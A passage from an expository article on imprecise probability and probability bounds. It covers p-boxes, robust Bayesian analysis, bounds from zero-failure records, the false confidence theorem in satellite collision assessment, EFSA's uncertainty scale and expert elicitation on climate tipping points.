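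Like bounds on events, the edges of a p-box can also leave out something the engineer knows. If she knows the range and that the mean is 10 days, the edges alone still allow a distribution with a mean of about 24 days, which is the right edge itself. Ferson and Siegrist's definition therefore lets a p-box include a known mean, variance or shape alongside its two edges.

### Sums with unknown dependence

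Suppose two quantities X and Y add up to more than 30. Then either X is more than 10 or Y is more than 20, since otherwise the total would be 30 at most. By the union bound, the probability of a total above 30 is at most P(X > 10) + P(Y > 20). The same argument works for any other way of splitting 30, such as 15 and 15, so the analyst tries every split and keeps the smallest answer. In general, for a total z:

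P(X + Y > z) ≤ the smallest value of P(X > x) + P(Y > y) over all x and y with x + y = z

A matching formula limits the probability of a small total. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had asked for the best possible bounds on a sum, and G. D. Makarov published an answer in 1981. *Probabilistic arithmetic. I* (Downs and Williamson, 1990) supplied numerical methods that work on p-boxes and also cover differences, products and quotients.

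In an example from Ferson and Siegrist, X and Y are each uniformly distributed between 1 and 25. If they are independent, the probability that their total is below 10 is about 5.6%. If their dependence is unknown, the probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1/3. It can't exceed 1/3 because a total below 10 requires X or Y to be below 5, and each has a 1/6 chance of that. The probability is zero if Y always equals 26 − X, which makes every total 26. It gets arbitrarily close to 1/3 if, whenever X is below 9, Y takes the value that brings the total to just under 10.

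Measuring the correlation between X and Y may do little to narrow the p-box for their total. When Ferson and Siegrist set the correlation to zero, the p-box was almost as wide as with no information about dependence. Correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and many kinds of dependence are compatible with a correlation of zero.

### Sums of independent quantities

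If the quantities are independent, the analyst can cut each p-box into horizontal slices and treat each slice as an interval with a weight. For example, the engineer could cut her parallelogram for the outage into three slices of height 1/3. In the bottom slice, the left edge starts at 0 days and the right edge ends at 20 days, so the slice becomes the interval [0, 20] with a weight of 1/3. The other two become [10, 30] and [20, 40].

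Using the outermost ends of each slice widens the box but never excludes a distribution that the original box allowed. With 100 slices, the number Ferson and colleagues use as a standard, the intervals would be about 10 days wide instead of 20.

Now suppose an inspection must follow the repair. It takes 2–4 days or 5–9 days, each with probability 1/2, and its length is independent of the outage. The engineer adds every pair of intervals and multiplies their weights, so each of the six totals has a weight of 1/6:

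| | Outage [0, 20] | Outage [10, 30] | Outage [20, 40] |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspection [2, 4]** | [2, 24] | [12, 34] | [22, 44] |
| **Inspection [5, 9]** | [5, 29] | [15, 39] | [25, 49] |

Only [25, 49] lies entirely above 24 days, so the lower probability of a total above 24 days is 1/6. Every interval except [2, 24] extends beyond 24 days, so the upper probability is 5/6. In Dempster-Shafer theory, which uses weighted intervals like these, the lower probability is called the belief and the upper probability is called the plausibility.

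If the engineer doesn't know whether the two lengths are independent, the six weights can take any values that add up to 1/3 in each column and 1/2 in each row. She can search through them with a linear programme. In this example the range widens to 0–1, because she could give [25, 49] no weight or give [2, 24] no weight.

### When the bounds contain the truth

The bounds on the result are guaranteed to contain the true distribution if every input p-box contains its true distribution and the analyst's formula and assumptions about dependence are correct. This is because the calculation allows for every combination of distributions inside the input boxes. If an input box is wrong, the result may still contain the true distribution, but it is not guaranteed to.

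Suppose the engineer in the three-step chain said the crew is late in at most 20% of storms, but the true figure is 40%. The true flood probability could then be as high as 0.3, while her calculation gives a limit of 0.2.

Errors like this are common when people estimate ranges by judgement. Ferson and colleagues cite research in which people's 98% confidence ranges missed the true value 20–45% of the time. They also warn against treating the largest value observed so far as the largest possible, because small samples rarely include the extremes.

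A p-box built from a confidence band is never certain to meet the conditions, because a 95% band is expected to miss the true distribution 5% of the time. The union bound partly addresses this by limiting the chance that at least one band in a calculation misses. With four 95% bands, that chance is at most 20%, so the whole procedure succeeds at least 80% of the time. In 2003, Ferson and colleagues considered the wider theory of calculating with confidence bands unfinished.

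An analyst who isn't sure of the formula can repeat the calculation with each candidate formula and take the outermost bounds. The result contains the truth if one of the candidates is correct, but it may not if they are all wrong.

### When the bounds are wider than they need to be

Valid bounds can be wider than the information requires. This usually happens when a quantity appears more than once in a formula. Suppose a generator fails each test with probability p, independently of other tests, and p is between 0.2 and 0.5. The chance that it fails the first test and passes the second is p × (1 − p). If the engineer treats the two factors as separate intervals, she gets [0.2, 0.5] × [0.5, 0.8], or 0.1 to 0.4. But the upper end requires p to be 0.5 in one factor and 0.2 in the other. The true range is 0.16 to 0.25.

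She can often avoid the problem by rewriting the formula so that the quantity appears only once. Here, p × (1 − p) equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)², which gives the correct range directly.

Repeated quantities cause a more serious error if the method assumes independence, because the result can then be too narrow. Suppose an outage lasts either 0 or 10 days with equal probability, and the cost formula adds its length twice. The sum is 20 days with probability 1/2, but a program that treats the two occurrences as independent would report 1/4. Ferson and colleagues recommend modelling repeated quantities as perfectly correlated when the formula can't be rewritten to remove the repetition.

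Converting a p-box into an expected value can also lose precision, as with the number of heads in Walley's two coin tosses. The total of the two uniform quantities between 1 and 25 has a mean of exactly 26 under any dependence, but its p-box only places the mean between 14 and 38. Those are the means of the p-box's two edges, and no single form of dependence produces a whole edge. The analyst should therefore calculate the mean separately.

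Combining boxes built from different facts has a similar limitation. If one box is built from the range and mean, and another from the range and most common value, the true distribution must lie in both. Their overlap is therefore valid, but it may be wider than a box built from all three facts at once.

### Comparison with Monte Carlo simulation

Most risk analysts would use Monte Carlo simulation for these problems. A computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to build a distribution of results. The analyst must specify a precise distribution for each input and exactly how the inputs depend on each other, so an analyst who has only a range for an input has to add assumptions.

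Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, asked an email list of risk analysts what can be said about the product of A and B if A is between 0.2 and 0.4, B is between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known about them. About two thirds of the 55 people who replied multiplied the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds to get a range of 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third suggested a probabilistic method, usually a simulation with uniform distributions for A and B.

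The simulation gives the same range but also assigns probabilities to the values within it. If A and B are uniform and independent, the product exceeds 0.18 only 2.6% of the time. Nothing in the problem supports that figure, because A could be 0.4 and B could be 0.5 every time. The probability that the product exceeds 0.18 could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The effect grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a project has ten costs, each known only to be between €0 and €1 million. The total is between €0 and €10 million. A simulation with independent uniform distributions gives a 95% probability that the total is between about €3.2 million and €6.8 million, even though nothing more is known about the costs.

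Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, conclude that analysts should not treat ignorance as chance variation. A common compromise is second-order Monte Carlo simulation, in which an outer loop draws the uncertain parameters and an inner loop draws the varying quantities. Ferson and Ginzburg object that the outer loop often requires assumptions the analyst cannot justify either.

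Many Bayesians would reject this argument. To them, a uniform distribution describes an analyst's degrees of belief, not how often each value occurs, so it can be a reasonable response to ignorance. Ferson acknowledges that his case depends on interpreting probabilities as frequencies, and that most theorists had abandoned this interpretation. He replies that a public risk assessment should report how often harm will occur, and that an analyst's beliefs are not evidence about that.

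The reply is less convincing when the ranges come from judgement. Beer, Ferson and Kreinovich (2012), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Engineering Analyses*, mention the criticism that an interval still requires exact numbers for its two endpoints. They defend intervals for problems where the extreme case matters. An engineer who must keep a floor beam from bending too far needs to know the largest deflection, but a uniform distribution over the possible loads gives her an average.

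Bounds can also make a practical difference when the input distributions are well known. Ferson illustrates this with a calculation typical of environmental exposure assessments, in which harm occurs if the product of two varying quantities exceeds a critical level of 14. Both quantities follow lognormal distributions, meaning their logarithms are normally distributed. The first has a median of 2 and typically varies by about 10%, and the second has a median of 5 and typically varies by about 20%.

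In a simulation that assumes independence, the product exceeds 14 in 6.5% of cases. If the dependence is unknown, Downs and Williamson's method gives a range of 0 to 25%. Raising the correlation in the simulation would not reach 25%, because even if the two quantities always rise and fall together, the product exceeds 14 only about 13% of the time. A regulator who tolerates up to 10% would approve the exposure based on the simulation, but given the bounds, she would first have to find out how the two quantities are related.

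## How far does a Bayesian answer depend on the prior?

Bayesian updating starts from a prior, the probability someone holds before seeing the evidence, and produces a posterior, the probability afterwards. Robust Bayesian analysis uses the generalised Bayes rule to update every prior in a chosen class, and reports the lowest and highest posterior. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) cites the statistician James Berger's argument for this approach, that nobody can state a prior without error, especially in limited time. According to *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), George Box and Peter Huber seem to have introduced the approach independently.

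### Choosing a class of priors

Suppose a bridge inspector puts the probability of a hidden crack at 0.05 but doesn't fully trust her figure, so she uses the contamination model and leaves 10% of her distribution open. If all of that 10% goes to there being no crack, the probability of a crack is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If all of it goes to there being a crack, the probability is 0.045 + 0.1 = 0.145. The range extends much further above 0.05 than below it because 0.05 is already close to zero.

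*Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) defines two other common classes. The total variation class allows the probability of any event to be wrong by up to a fixed amount. The density ratio class limits the error in the odds (for a crack, the probability of a crack divided by the probability of no crack).

An ultrasonic test then signals a crack. The signal is five times as probable if the bridge is cracked as if it is sound, so the likelihood ratio is 5, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 5:

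| Class of priors around 0.05 | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination of 10% | 0.045–0.145 | 0.19–0.46 |
| Total variation of 0.1 | 0–0.15 | 0–0.47 |
| Odds wrong by up to a factor of 3 | 0.017–0.136 | 0.08–0.44 |

The upper bounds are similar, but the lower bounds differ because the total variation class includes a prior that gives a crack zero probability, which no evidence can raise. An analyst who wants evidence to be able to raise the lower bound must therefore exclude that prior and have a reason for doing so.

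### When evidence narrows the range

Now suppose several inspectors have priors from 0.01 to 0.2. The lowest prior is odds of 1 to 99, which the test raises to 5 to 99, or a probability of about 0.05. The highest is odds of 1 to 4, which become 5 to 4, or about 0.56. The test has widened the range from 19 percentage points to about 51.

Measured in odds, the inspectors' disagreement is as large as it was before the test. The highest odds are still about 25 times the lowest, because the test multiplied both by 5. Any evidence whose likelihood ratio they all accept leaves this gap unchanged. Their probabilities move close together only when the evidence pushes all of them towards 0 or towards 1. A likelihood ratio of 1,000, for example, would give a range of 0.91 to 0.996. If they also disagree about the test, and its likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 10, the posterior range is 0.02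 to 0.71.

*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) uses "dilation" for any posterior range wider than the prior range. In a stricter sense, dilation means that the range widens whatever the evidence. The inspectors' range fits only the first definition, because it widened when the test signalled a crack but would have narrowed to 0.002–0.05 after a result with a likelihood ratio of 1/5.

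Repeated observations of the same process can do more than a single test. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance of happening on each of n independent trials. A beta prior for that chance works like a batch of s imaginary trials, with the event happening in a share t of them. After k events in n real trials, the probability of the event on the next trial is:

(k + st) / (n + s)

The imprecise beta model, Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model for two outcomes, fixes s and allows every t between 0 and 1. The probability of an event on the next trial then lies between k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s). The width of this range is s/(n + s). If s is 2, the width shrinks from 1 before any trials to about 0.02 after 100.

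One argument for varying t is that the obvious neutral choice, a uniform one, depends on how the analyst groups the outcomes, as *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) points out. With the outcomes "failure" and "no failure", t is 1/2 for failure. If she splits failures into minor and major, the total for failure becomes 2/3.

If the analyst also gives a range for s, the posterior range narrows more slowly when the data conflict with the prior. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, use a fictional example of two power lines that supply the same customers. National statistics suggest that 10–20% of failures affect both lines, but 3 of the 11 failures on this network (27%) did. With s between 1 and 4, their formula gives a posterior range of 0.227 to 0.267. With s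 fixed at 4, the range would be two thirds as wide.

### No events in n trials

For rare catastrophes, the record often contains no events. Suppose a reactor's automatic shutdown system has worked on all 100 test demands. Let p be its chance of failing on any one demand, and assume p is constant and the demands are independent.

If each trial has probability p of failure, the chance of 100 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. Any higher p would make a perfect record less than 5% likely, so 2.95% is the upper limit for p at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n after n trials without a failure, which gives 3% here.

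Saying that p is below 3% with a probability of 95% requires a prior, and the rule of three doesn't use one. An analyst who starts with a uniform prior for p can conclude that p is below 2.9% with a posterior probability of 95%, which is nearly the same figure. The 3% is also not an estimate of p, which could be one in a billion.

In the imprecise beta model with s = 2, the probability of a failure on the next demand after n demands without one is between 0 and 2/(n + 2), which is about 2% here. The upper end comes from a prior equivalent to two imaginary demands that both ended in failure. Unlike the rule of three, this is a bound on a probability, but it isn't a bound on p itself, which has a substantial chance of exceeding 2% under that same prior.

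The bound depends heavily on s, rising from 1% when s is 1 to about 9% when s is 10. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014) gives the same formula, s/(s + n), for the upper probability of seeing a value larger than any so far. The formula has the advantage of requiring no theory about how the unseen values are distributed.

The customary value of s is 2, but Troffaes and colleagues found it too small for events that have never occurred. They studied a system with four redundant components and a record of 36 failures, none of which involved three components at once. The prior upper probability that a failure would involve exactly three was 1.5%. With s = 2, the record reduces it to about 0.08%, a drop they considered far too fast. With s = 10, it falls to 0.33%. They suggested choosing the upper value of s by asking how many uneventful observations would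 persuade the analyst to halve her upper probability, and they settled on a range of 1 to 10 for s.

Software reliability researchers, including Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and Zhao, developed **conservative Bayesian inference** for assessors who can justify a few beliefs but not a whole prior. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a failure probability is below 0.001. The assessor updates every prior that fits this belief and reports the worst result.

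For the shutdown system, the prior that gives the highest probability of failure on the next demand puts 90% of its weight at p = 0.001, the highest value the belief allows. Before any tests, the worst place for the other 10% is certain failure, which makes the probability of failure about 10%. But a system that always fails could not have passed 100 tests, so weight placed there has no effect after the tests. The worst place for the 10% is then near p = 0.011, where the risk is 11 times higher than at 0.001 but a system could still pass all 100 tests. This gives a 0.14% probability of failure on the next demand, the highest that any prior fitting the belief can give.

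This figure is much lower than 2% or 3% because the assessor brought a strong belief with her. If she were only 50% confident that p is below 0.001, the bound would be 0.38%. If she had no beliefs about p, the method would give no useful bound, because the class would include a prior that is sure p is 0.99 and stays sure after any number of successes. (Whether anyone can learn from such a starting point is a separate dispute.)

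All these bounds weaken over longer periods:

| Method, after 100 successes | Failure on the next demand | At least one failure in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (95% confidence) | At most 3% | At most 95% |
| Imprecise beta model, s = 2 | 0–2% | 0–75% |
| Uniform prior | 1% | 50% |
| Conservative Bayesian inference, 90% belief | At most 0.14% | At most 12% |

The last row required a new search for each column. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that no single prior is the worst for every question, and that using the wrong one always makes the answer too optimistic. Suppose the assessor wants to know how confident she can be, after 100 successes, that p is at most 0.001. If she reuses the prior with 10% of its weight near 0.011, her confidence rises from 90% to 96%. But another prior that fits her belief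 puts that 10% barely above 0.001 and the rest so close to it that she can hardly distinguish the two by testing. Her worst-case confidence therefore stays at 90%, and would still be 90% after a million successes.

The tests do support weaker claims. Her worst-case confidence that p is at most 3% rises from 90% to more than 99%.

*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* finds a similar contrast more generally. Classes of priors with a few adjustable parameters, such as the imprecise beta model, tend to give robust answers, while much larger classes, which fix a few features of the prior and leave the rest free, can give answers that barely change with the data. An assessor can narrow a large class by stating more beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the worst-case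 answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as her stated beliefs come closer to a complete prior.

None of the four methods allows for real demands being harsher than the tests, as they would be if the pumping station's generator were tested only on dry days.

### Satellites and false confidence

One response to doubtful priors is to report a range of posteriors. Some statisticians have a more basic objection: any precise posterior can be systematically misleading when there is no real prior information. Their main example is the decision satellite operators face about whether to move a satellite when another object is about to pass close to it.

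*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) describes a simple version. Tracking estimates the gap between two satellites at their closest approach in two directions, each with a typical error of σ. The satellites collide if the true gap is smaller than their combined radius. The standard calculation treats every possible gap as equally probable beforehand, so the posterior is a bell-shaped distribution centred on the estimate. The probability of collision is the posterior probability that the gap is smaller than the combined radius.

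Suppose the estimated gap is 5 metres and the combined radius is 2 metres:

| Typical tracking error | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.08% |
| 3.5 m | 5.9% |
| 10 m | 1.7% |
| 25 m | 0.3% |
| 100 m | 0.02% |

As the tracking gets worse, the computed probability of a collision first rises, because the estimate no longer rules one out. Then it falls, because the probability distribution spreads over a larger area while the collision zone stays the same size. Operators call this fall probability dilution, and it can hide a real collision course. If the tracking error is ten times the combined radius, the computed probability of a miss is at least 99.5% whatever the estimated gap is, even zero.

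*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) proves that dilution is a special case of a general problem. Suppose a method turns data into a probability distribution with a density for an unknown quantity. Then for any probability threshold that counts as confidence, such as 95%, and any frequency below 100%, such as 99%, there is a false hypothesis to which the method gives a probability above the threshold in more than that percentage of repeated data sets.

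*An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) explains the proof, which starts with a small region around the true value. If the density has an upper limit, a small enough region will almost always receive very little probability. The false hypothesis that the true value lies outside the region then receives almost all of the probability.

The theorem would seem trivial if it applied only to hypotheses like "this length isn't within a nanometre of 5 metres", because few people would be misled by a high probability for that, even if it were false. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, argues that the problem can also arise with ordinary hypotheses. He simulated 1,000 data sets of 25 points around a straight line that crosses zero at −3, and calculated a standard Bayesian posterior for each. The posterior often gave a high probability to the false hypothesis that the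 line crosses zero above −1.

The theorem shows only that affected hypotheses exist. Martin currently conjectures that the problem tends to arise for non-linear functions of the model's parameters, such as the ratio that determines where a line crosses zero. Distance is also non-linear, and Cunen and colleagues blame the combination of a vague prior with a non-linear quantity. A prior that is flat over a plane gives large distances much more weight than small ones, because much more of the plane's area lies far from the centre than near it. *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) identifies one broad group of hypotheses that the problem does not affect.

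### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that the theorem describes how often the data mislead when the truth is fixed, whereas a decision-maker has the data and doesn't know the truth. Suppose there are 10,000 encounters with an estimated gap of zero and a tracking error ten times the combined radius. If the true gaps are spread evenly, about 50 of these encounters end in a collision, so a collision probability of 0.5% was correct. The operators of those 50 satellites had all computed a 99.5% probability of safety, but on this view a 99.5% probability should fail that often, and the way to protect those satellites is better tracking.

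The reply depends on the prior being a reasonable description of real encounters. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman accept that the flat prior may be justifiable on Bayesian grounds, since before the analysis there is no reason to favour one gap over another. But they add that this doesn't make all gaps equally frequent. They combined the collision probabilities for the Hubble Space Telescope's encounters from 2021 to 2024 and got a total of about 1.2%, which they consider questionable to read as 12 collisions per 1,000 such periods. A Bayesian with data on how often satellites pass at each distance could replace the flat prior. The theorem would then be a weaker objection, because Martin's argument concerns cases without genuine prior information.

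A low probability of collision can still prompt action. NASA's conjunction assessment programme acts when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, according to Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*. The computed 99.5% chance of safety leaves a collision risk 50 times that threshold, so the satellite would move. But this rule cannot trigger a move once the tracking error is more than about 71 times the combined radius, because no estimate can then produce a probability above the threshold. Hejduk, Snow and Newman acknowledge in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that the measure can give a false sense of safety.

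Balch and his co-authors proposed moving a satellite whenever its region of uncertainty overlaps with another object's. Hejduk and Snow object that each manoeuvre uses fuel and interrupts the mission, and that poor tracking calls for larger manoeuvres. Operators also already accept a similar risk from debris they can't see. In one NASA model, low orbit contains about 300,000 objects large enough to disable a satellite, of which only about 25,000 are tracked. Hejduk and Snow want anyone who proposes a replacement measure to show how many false alarms it would cause. This is a good argument about when to move a satellite, but it doesn't establish that the computed probability accurately measures the risk.

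### Possibility measures

Cunen and colleagues propose replacing the posterior with a confidence distribution, which combines a quantity's confidence limits at every confidence level. With an estimated gap of 5, a tracking error of 2.5 and a combined radius of 2, the Bayesian probability of a collision is about 5%, while the confidence in a collision is 22%. Martin, Balch and Ferson reply that confidence distributions work only for one-sided statements, such as "the gap is at most 2" (*Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, 2021). When the true gap was 2, their simulated confidence distributions tended to give high confidence to the false claim that it was either below 1.5 or above 2.5. This criticism doesn't affect the rule of three, which is a one-sided confidence limit.

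Martin's own solution gives each hypothesis a lower and an upper probability, with no prior. It has three steps:

1. For each possible value of the unknown quantity, calculate how well it explains the data compared with the best-fitting value.
2. Calculate how often data generated by that value would fit it as badly as the real data do, or worse. This frequency is the value's possibility. The best-fitting value has a possibility of 1.
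3. The upper probability of a hypothesis is the highest possibility of any value it includes. Its lower probability is one minus the upper probability of its negation.

Step 3 takes a maximum where a Bayesian would add up probability over a region, so the size of the region a hypothesis covers does not by itself raise its upper probability. The method also has a guarantee that precise posteriors lack. If a hypothesis is true, its upper probability will be 5% or less in at most 5% of repeated data sets, and the same holds for every other percentage.

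For the shutdown system with 100 successes, the best-fitting value of p is 0. A value of 3% has a possibility of about 0.05, and higher values have less. The hypothesis that p is at least 3% therefore has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of about 5%. These bounds apply to the probability of the hypothesis itself, whereas the rule of three alone gave only a confidence limit.

Meeting the guarantee can make the bounds wide. The formula in Martin and colleagues' response, applied to the confidence distribution for the satellites, gives a collision probability between 0 and 44%. An operator can't tell from that range whether the probability is above a threshold of 1 in 10,000, and would need a different rule for deciding when to move. Bounds of 0 and 100% would also meet the guarantee, so Martin treats efficiency, meaning how much the method lets us learn from the data, as a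 separate requirement.

He also acknowledges that complete ignorance is rare in practice. The basic method uses no prior information, so an assessor with good reason to be 90% confident that p is below 0.001 could not use that belief. Martin and others are working on versions that accept partial prior information.

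## How have scientific assessments stated conclusions as bounds?

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, requires its scientists to state how uncertain their conclusions are. They should give numbers, which may be ranges, as far as they can. EFSA's Scientific Committee set out the rules in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) and explained the reasoning in a longer companion opinion, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018).

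### EFSA's scale

EFSA's term for a range or one-sided bound on a probability is "approximate probability". Its recommended scale has nine ranges, eight of which pair up as opposites:

| Term | Probability | Opposite term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 99–100% | Almost impossible | 0–1% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% | Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
| Very likely | 90–95% | Very unlikely | 5–10% |
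| Likely | 66–90% | Unlikely | 10–33% |

The middle range, 33–66%, is called "about as likely as not". Assessors can also use two wider ranges, "more likely than not" for anything over 50% and "inconclusive", "cannot conclude" or "unknown" for 0–100%.

EFSA adapted the scale from one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's terms are one-sided, so "likely" covers any probability above 66%, including 95%. EFSA tried the IPCC scale in an assessment of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and found that experts could sometimes rule out the higher categories too. It therefore gave each term both a lower and an upper limit, and "likely" on its scale excludes a probability of 95%.

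Assessors who can give a precise probability, or a range that better describes their judgement, should do so instead of using these ranges. They can also combine several ranges. An assessor who feels very unsure can start with 0–100% and remove the parts she doesn't find credible. If she can't remove any, she must report the question as inconclusive. Assessors must print the numbers beside any term they use from the scale.

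The scale expresses uncertainty about a fact, not how often something happens. An assessor could use it for the probability that more than 1% of children exceed a safe dose, but not for the percentage of children who do.

### Why EFSA accepts bounds

In the companion opinion, Benford and colleagues give several reasons for allowing ranges. Experts often find it easier to judge that a probability is below some figure than to give the probability itself, and if that figure is low enough, decision-makers may need nothing more. Some experts also think a single number would exaggerate how precise their judgement is. A wider range can also show that the evidence is weak, although Benford and colleagues acknowledge that traditional Bayesians would reject this use.

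The guidance also gives a practical answer to the worry that every probability judgement needs a further probability to measure its reliability. Benford and colleagues tell assessors to choose a range wide enough to cover their doubts about their own judgement, without assigning a further probability.

The IPCC advised using its scale only when the evidence is robust or experts largely agree. EFSA allows its experts to give a probability for any well-defined question, so a bound from them does not by itself imply good evidence.

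EFSA published conclusions that amounted to bounds before it had its probability scale. In some assessments, it concluded that the uncertainties were more likely to make it overestimate a risk than underestimate it. The companion opinion treats this as a probability of more than 50%. This bound is weak because it allows a 49% chance that the assessment underestimated the risk and doesn't limit the size of the error.

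Sometimes assessors can't quantify part of the problem. In 2008 EFSA reached a conditional conclusion about melamine, an industrial chemical that had contaminated Chinese milk products. It reported that consumers in a high-exposure scenario would exceed the tolerable daily intake, but that it didn't know whether the scenario might occur in Europe. In such cases the guidance forbids assessors to call the unquantified part "negligible" or "unlikely", because anyone who can justify those words can also give at least a rough probability.

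### Adding up the chances of error

EFSA's simple form of probability bounds analysis needs only a threshold for each input and a limit on the probability that the input exceeds it. Suppose a contaminant's concentration in a food exceeds 10 mg/kg with a probability below 10%, and a person's consumption of the food exceeds 0.2 kg a day with a probability below 5%. If neither input exceeds its threshold, the daily intake is at most 10 × 0.2 = 2 mg. By the union bound, the probability that intake exceeds 2 mg is below 10% + 5% = 15%, regardless of how the two uncertainties depend on each other.

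The same reasoning can compare exposure with a harmful dose. Let e and d be two doses, with e below d. The assessors judge that:

- exposure exceeds e with a probability of at most 0.05
- the harmful dose is below d with a probability of at most 0.03

If exposure is at most e and the harmful dose is at least d, exposure is below the harmful dose. Exposure can therefore exceed the harmful dose only if exposure is above e or the harmful dose is below d. The probability that at least one of these is true is at most 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08.

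Assuming independence would lower this figure only to 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or 0.0785. The true probability of harm could still be far below 8%, because an exposure slightly above e may still be below the harmful dose. To get a lower figure, the assessors would have to say more about how probable different exposures and harmful doses are.

The method also works only if e is no higher than d. Otherwise, exposure could exceed the harmful dose without either limit failing, and the sum would not be a valid bound. The assessors may try other thresholds, as long as each probability is their genuine judgement and the judgements are consistent. For example, they can't say that exposure is more likely to exceed 3 mg than 2 mg.

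The companion opinion applies the method to one-year-olds eating chocolate made with contaminated milk powder. The worst-case exposure is the melamine concentration in the powder, times the share of powder in the chocolate, times the amount of chocolate eaten in a day, divided by the child's body weight:

| Input | Threshold | Probability that the true worst case is more extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Highest concentration | 3,750 mg/kg | At most 3.5% |
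| Highest share of milk powder | 0.295 | At most 2% |
| Highest consumption | 0.095 kg | At most 2.5% |
| Lowest body weight | 5.6 kg | At most 2% |

The thresholds give an exposure of 18.8 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the probabilities add up to 10%. The probability that the worst case exceeds 18.8 mg per kilogram is therefore at most 10%. Benford and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the arithmetic, so the result is not a finding about melamine.

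To bound exposure for most children instead of the worst case, assessors can use the union bound twice. The first use covers variation between children. Suppose the assessors pick a concentration that only 2% of cases exceed, and a value for each of the other three inputs that only 1% of cases go beyond. Then at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5% of exposures are higher than these four values imply. The second use covers the assessors' uncertainty about the four values. For each value, they set a threshold that it has at most a 2.5% probability of exceeding (or, for body weight, of falling below). In the opinion's example, the probability that the 95th percentile of exposure is above 13.9 mg per kilogram is then at most 4 × 2.5% = 10%.

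### Are these lower and upper probabilities?

In the guidance, a probability range means that the assessors judge their probability would lie within it if they took the time to specify it precisely. This is Levi's "black box" reading of an interval.

The companion opinion also lets assessors widen a range because their evidence is weak, which more time spent on elicitation wouldn't change. That use fits Walley's theory better. The opinion describes his buying and selling prices, and says that either ordinary or imprecise probability theory can justify the bounds method. It also says the calculations are the same whatever the reason for the range.

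That is true of the calculations, but the two readings differ on which bets a person may decline. EFSA doesn't need to settle this dispute because its assessors only describe the uncertainty, and officials decide what to do about it.

EFSA also uses only a small part of the theory. Its simple method takes and returns only bounds on the probabilities of events, so it cannot use comparisons such as "this additive is more likely to be toxic than that one". EFSA notes in the companion opinion that the general theory can handle more detailed judgements, but that the calculations are harder and few people had applied them.

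### Climate tipping points

In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked scientists for lower and upper probabilities that global warming will trigger a major and lasting change in the climate system. They asked for bounds because data were scarce and models of the underlying processes were limited. They explicitly used the betting interpretation of these bounds.

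Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts completed an interactive computer questionnaire. Each chose which tipping points to comment on, and 43 of them gave probabilities. The main analysis covers five events:

| Tipping point | What would have to happen | Experts who gave ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic overturning circulation | Convection in the Labrador Sea stops for good, and deep water flow over the Greenland-Scotland ridge falls by at least 80% | 16 |
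| Greenland ice sheet | Greenland becomes largely free of ice | 13 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | West Antarctica becomes an archipelago | 14 |
| Amazon rainforest | At least half of it turns into seasonal forest, savannah or grassland, with people clearing no more than 20% | 10 |
| El Niño | Average conditions in the Pacific shift towards those of an El Niño | 10 |

Ice sheets can take many centuries to melt, so the questions were about "triggering" a change, meaning that it begins or becomes inevitable. The experts answered separately for three warming paths to 2200: below 2 °C, 2–4 °C and above 4 °C, relative to 2000.

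Experts completed the questionnaire for each range in three steps. They first judged whether triggering the change was more or less probable than not triggering it. They then crossed out the verbal probability terms that didn't fit their beliefs, and finally gave cautious lower and upper bounds. The program checked their answers for consistency, and they could revise them later.

The ranges were wide, with a third covering at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. Even so, for warming above 4 °C, most of the experts on each tipping point gave a lower bound above 0.1.

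### From individual ranges to "at least 16%"

Kriegler and colleagues combined only the answers of the "core experts" on each tipping point, broadly those who had rated their own expertise on it highest. They averaged these experts' lower probabilities and, separately, their upper probabilities.

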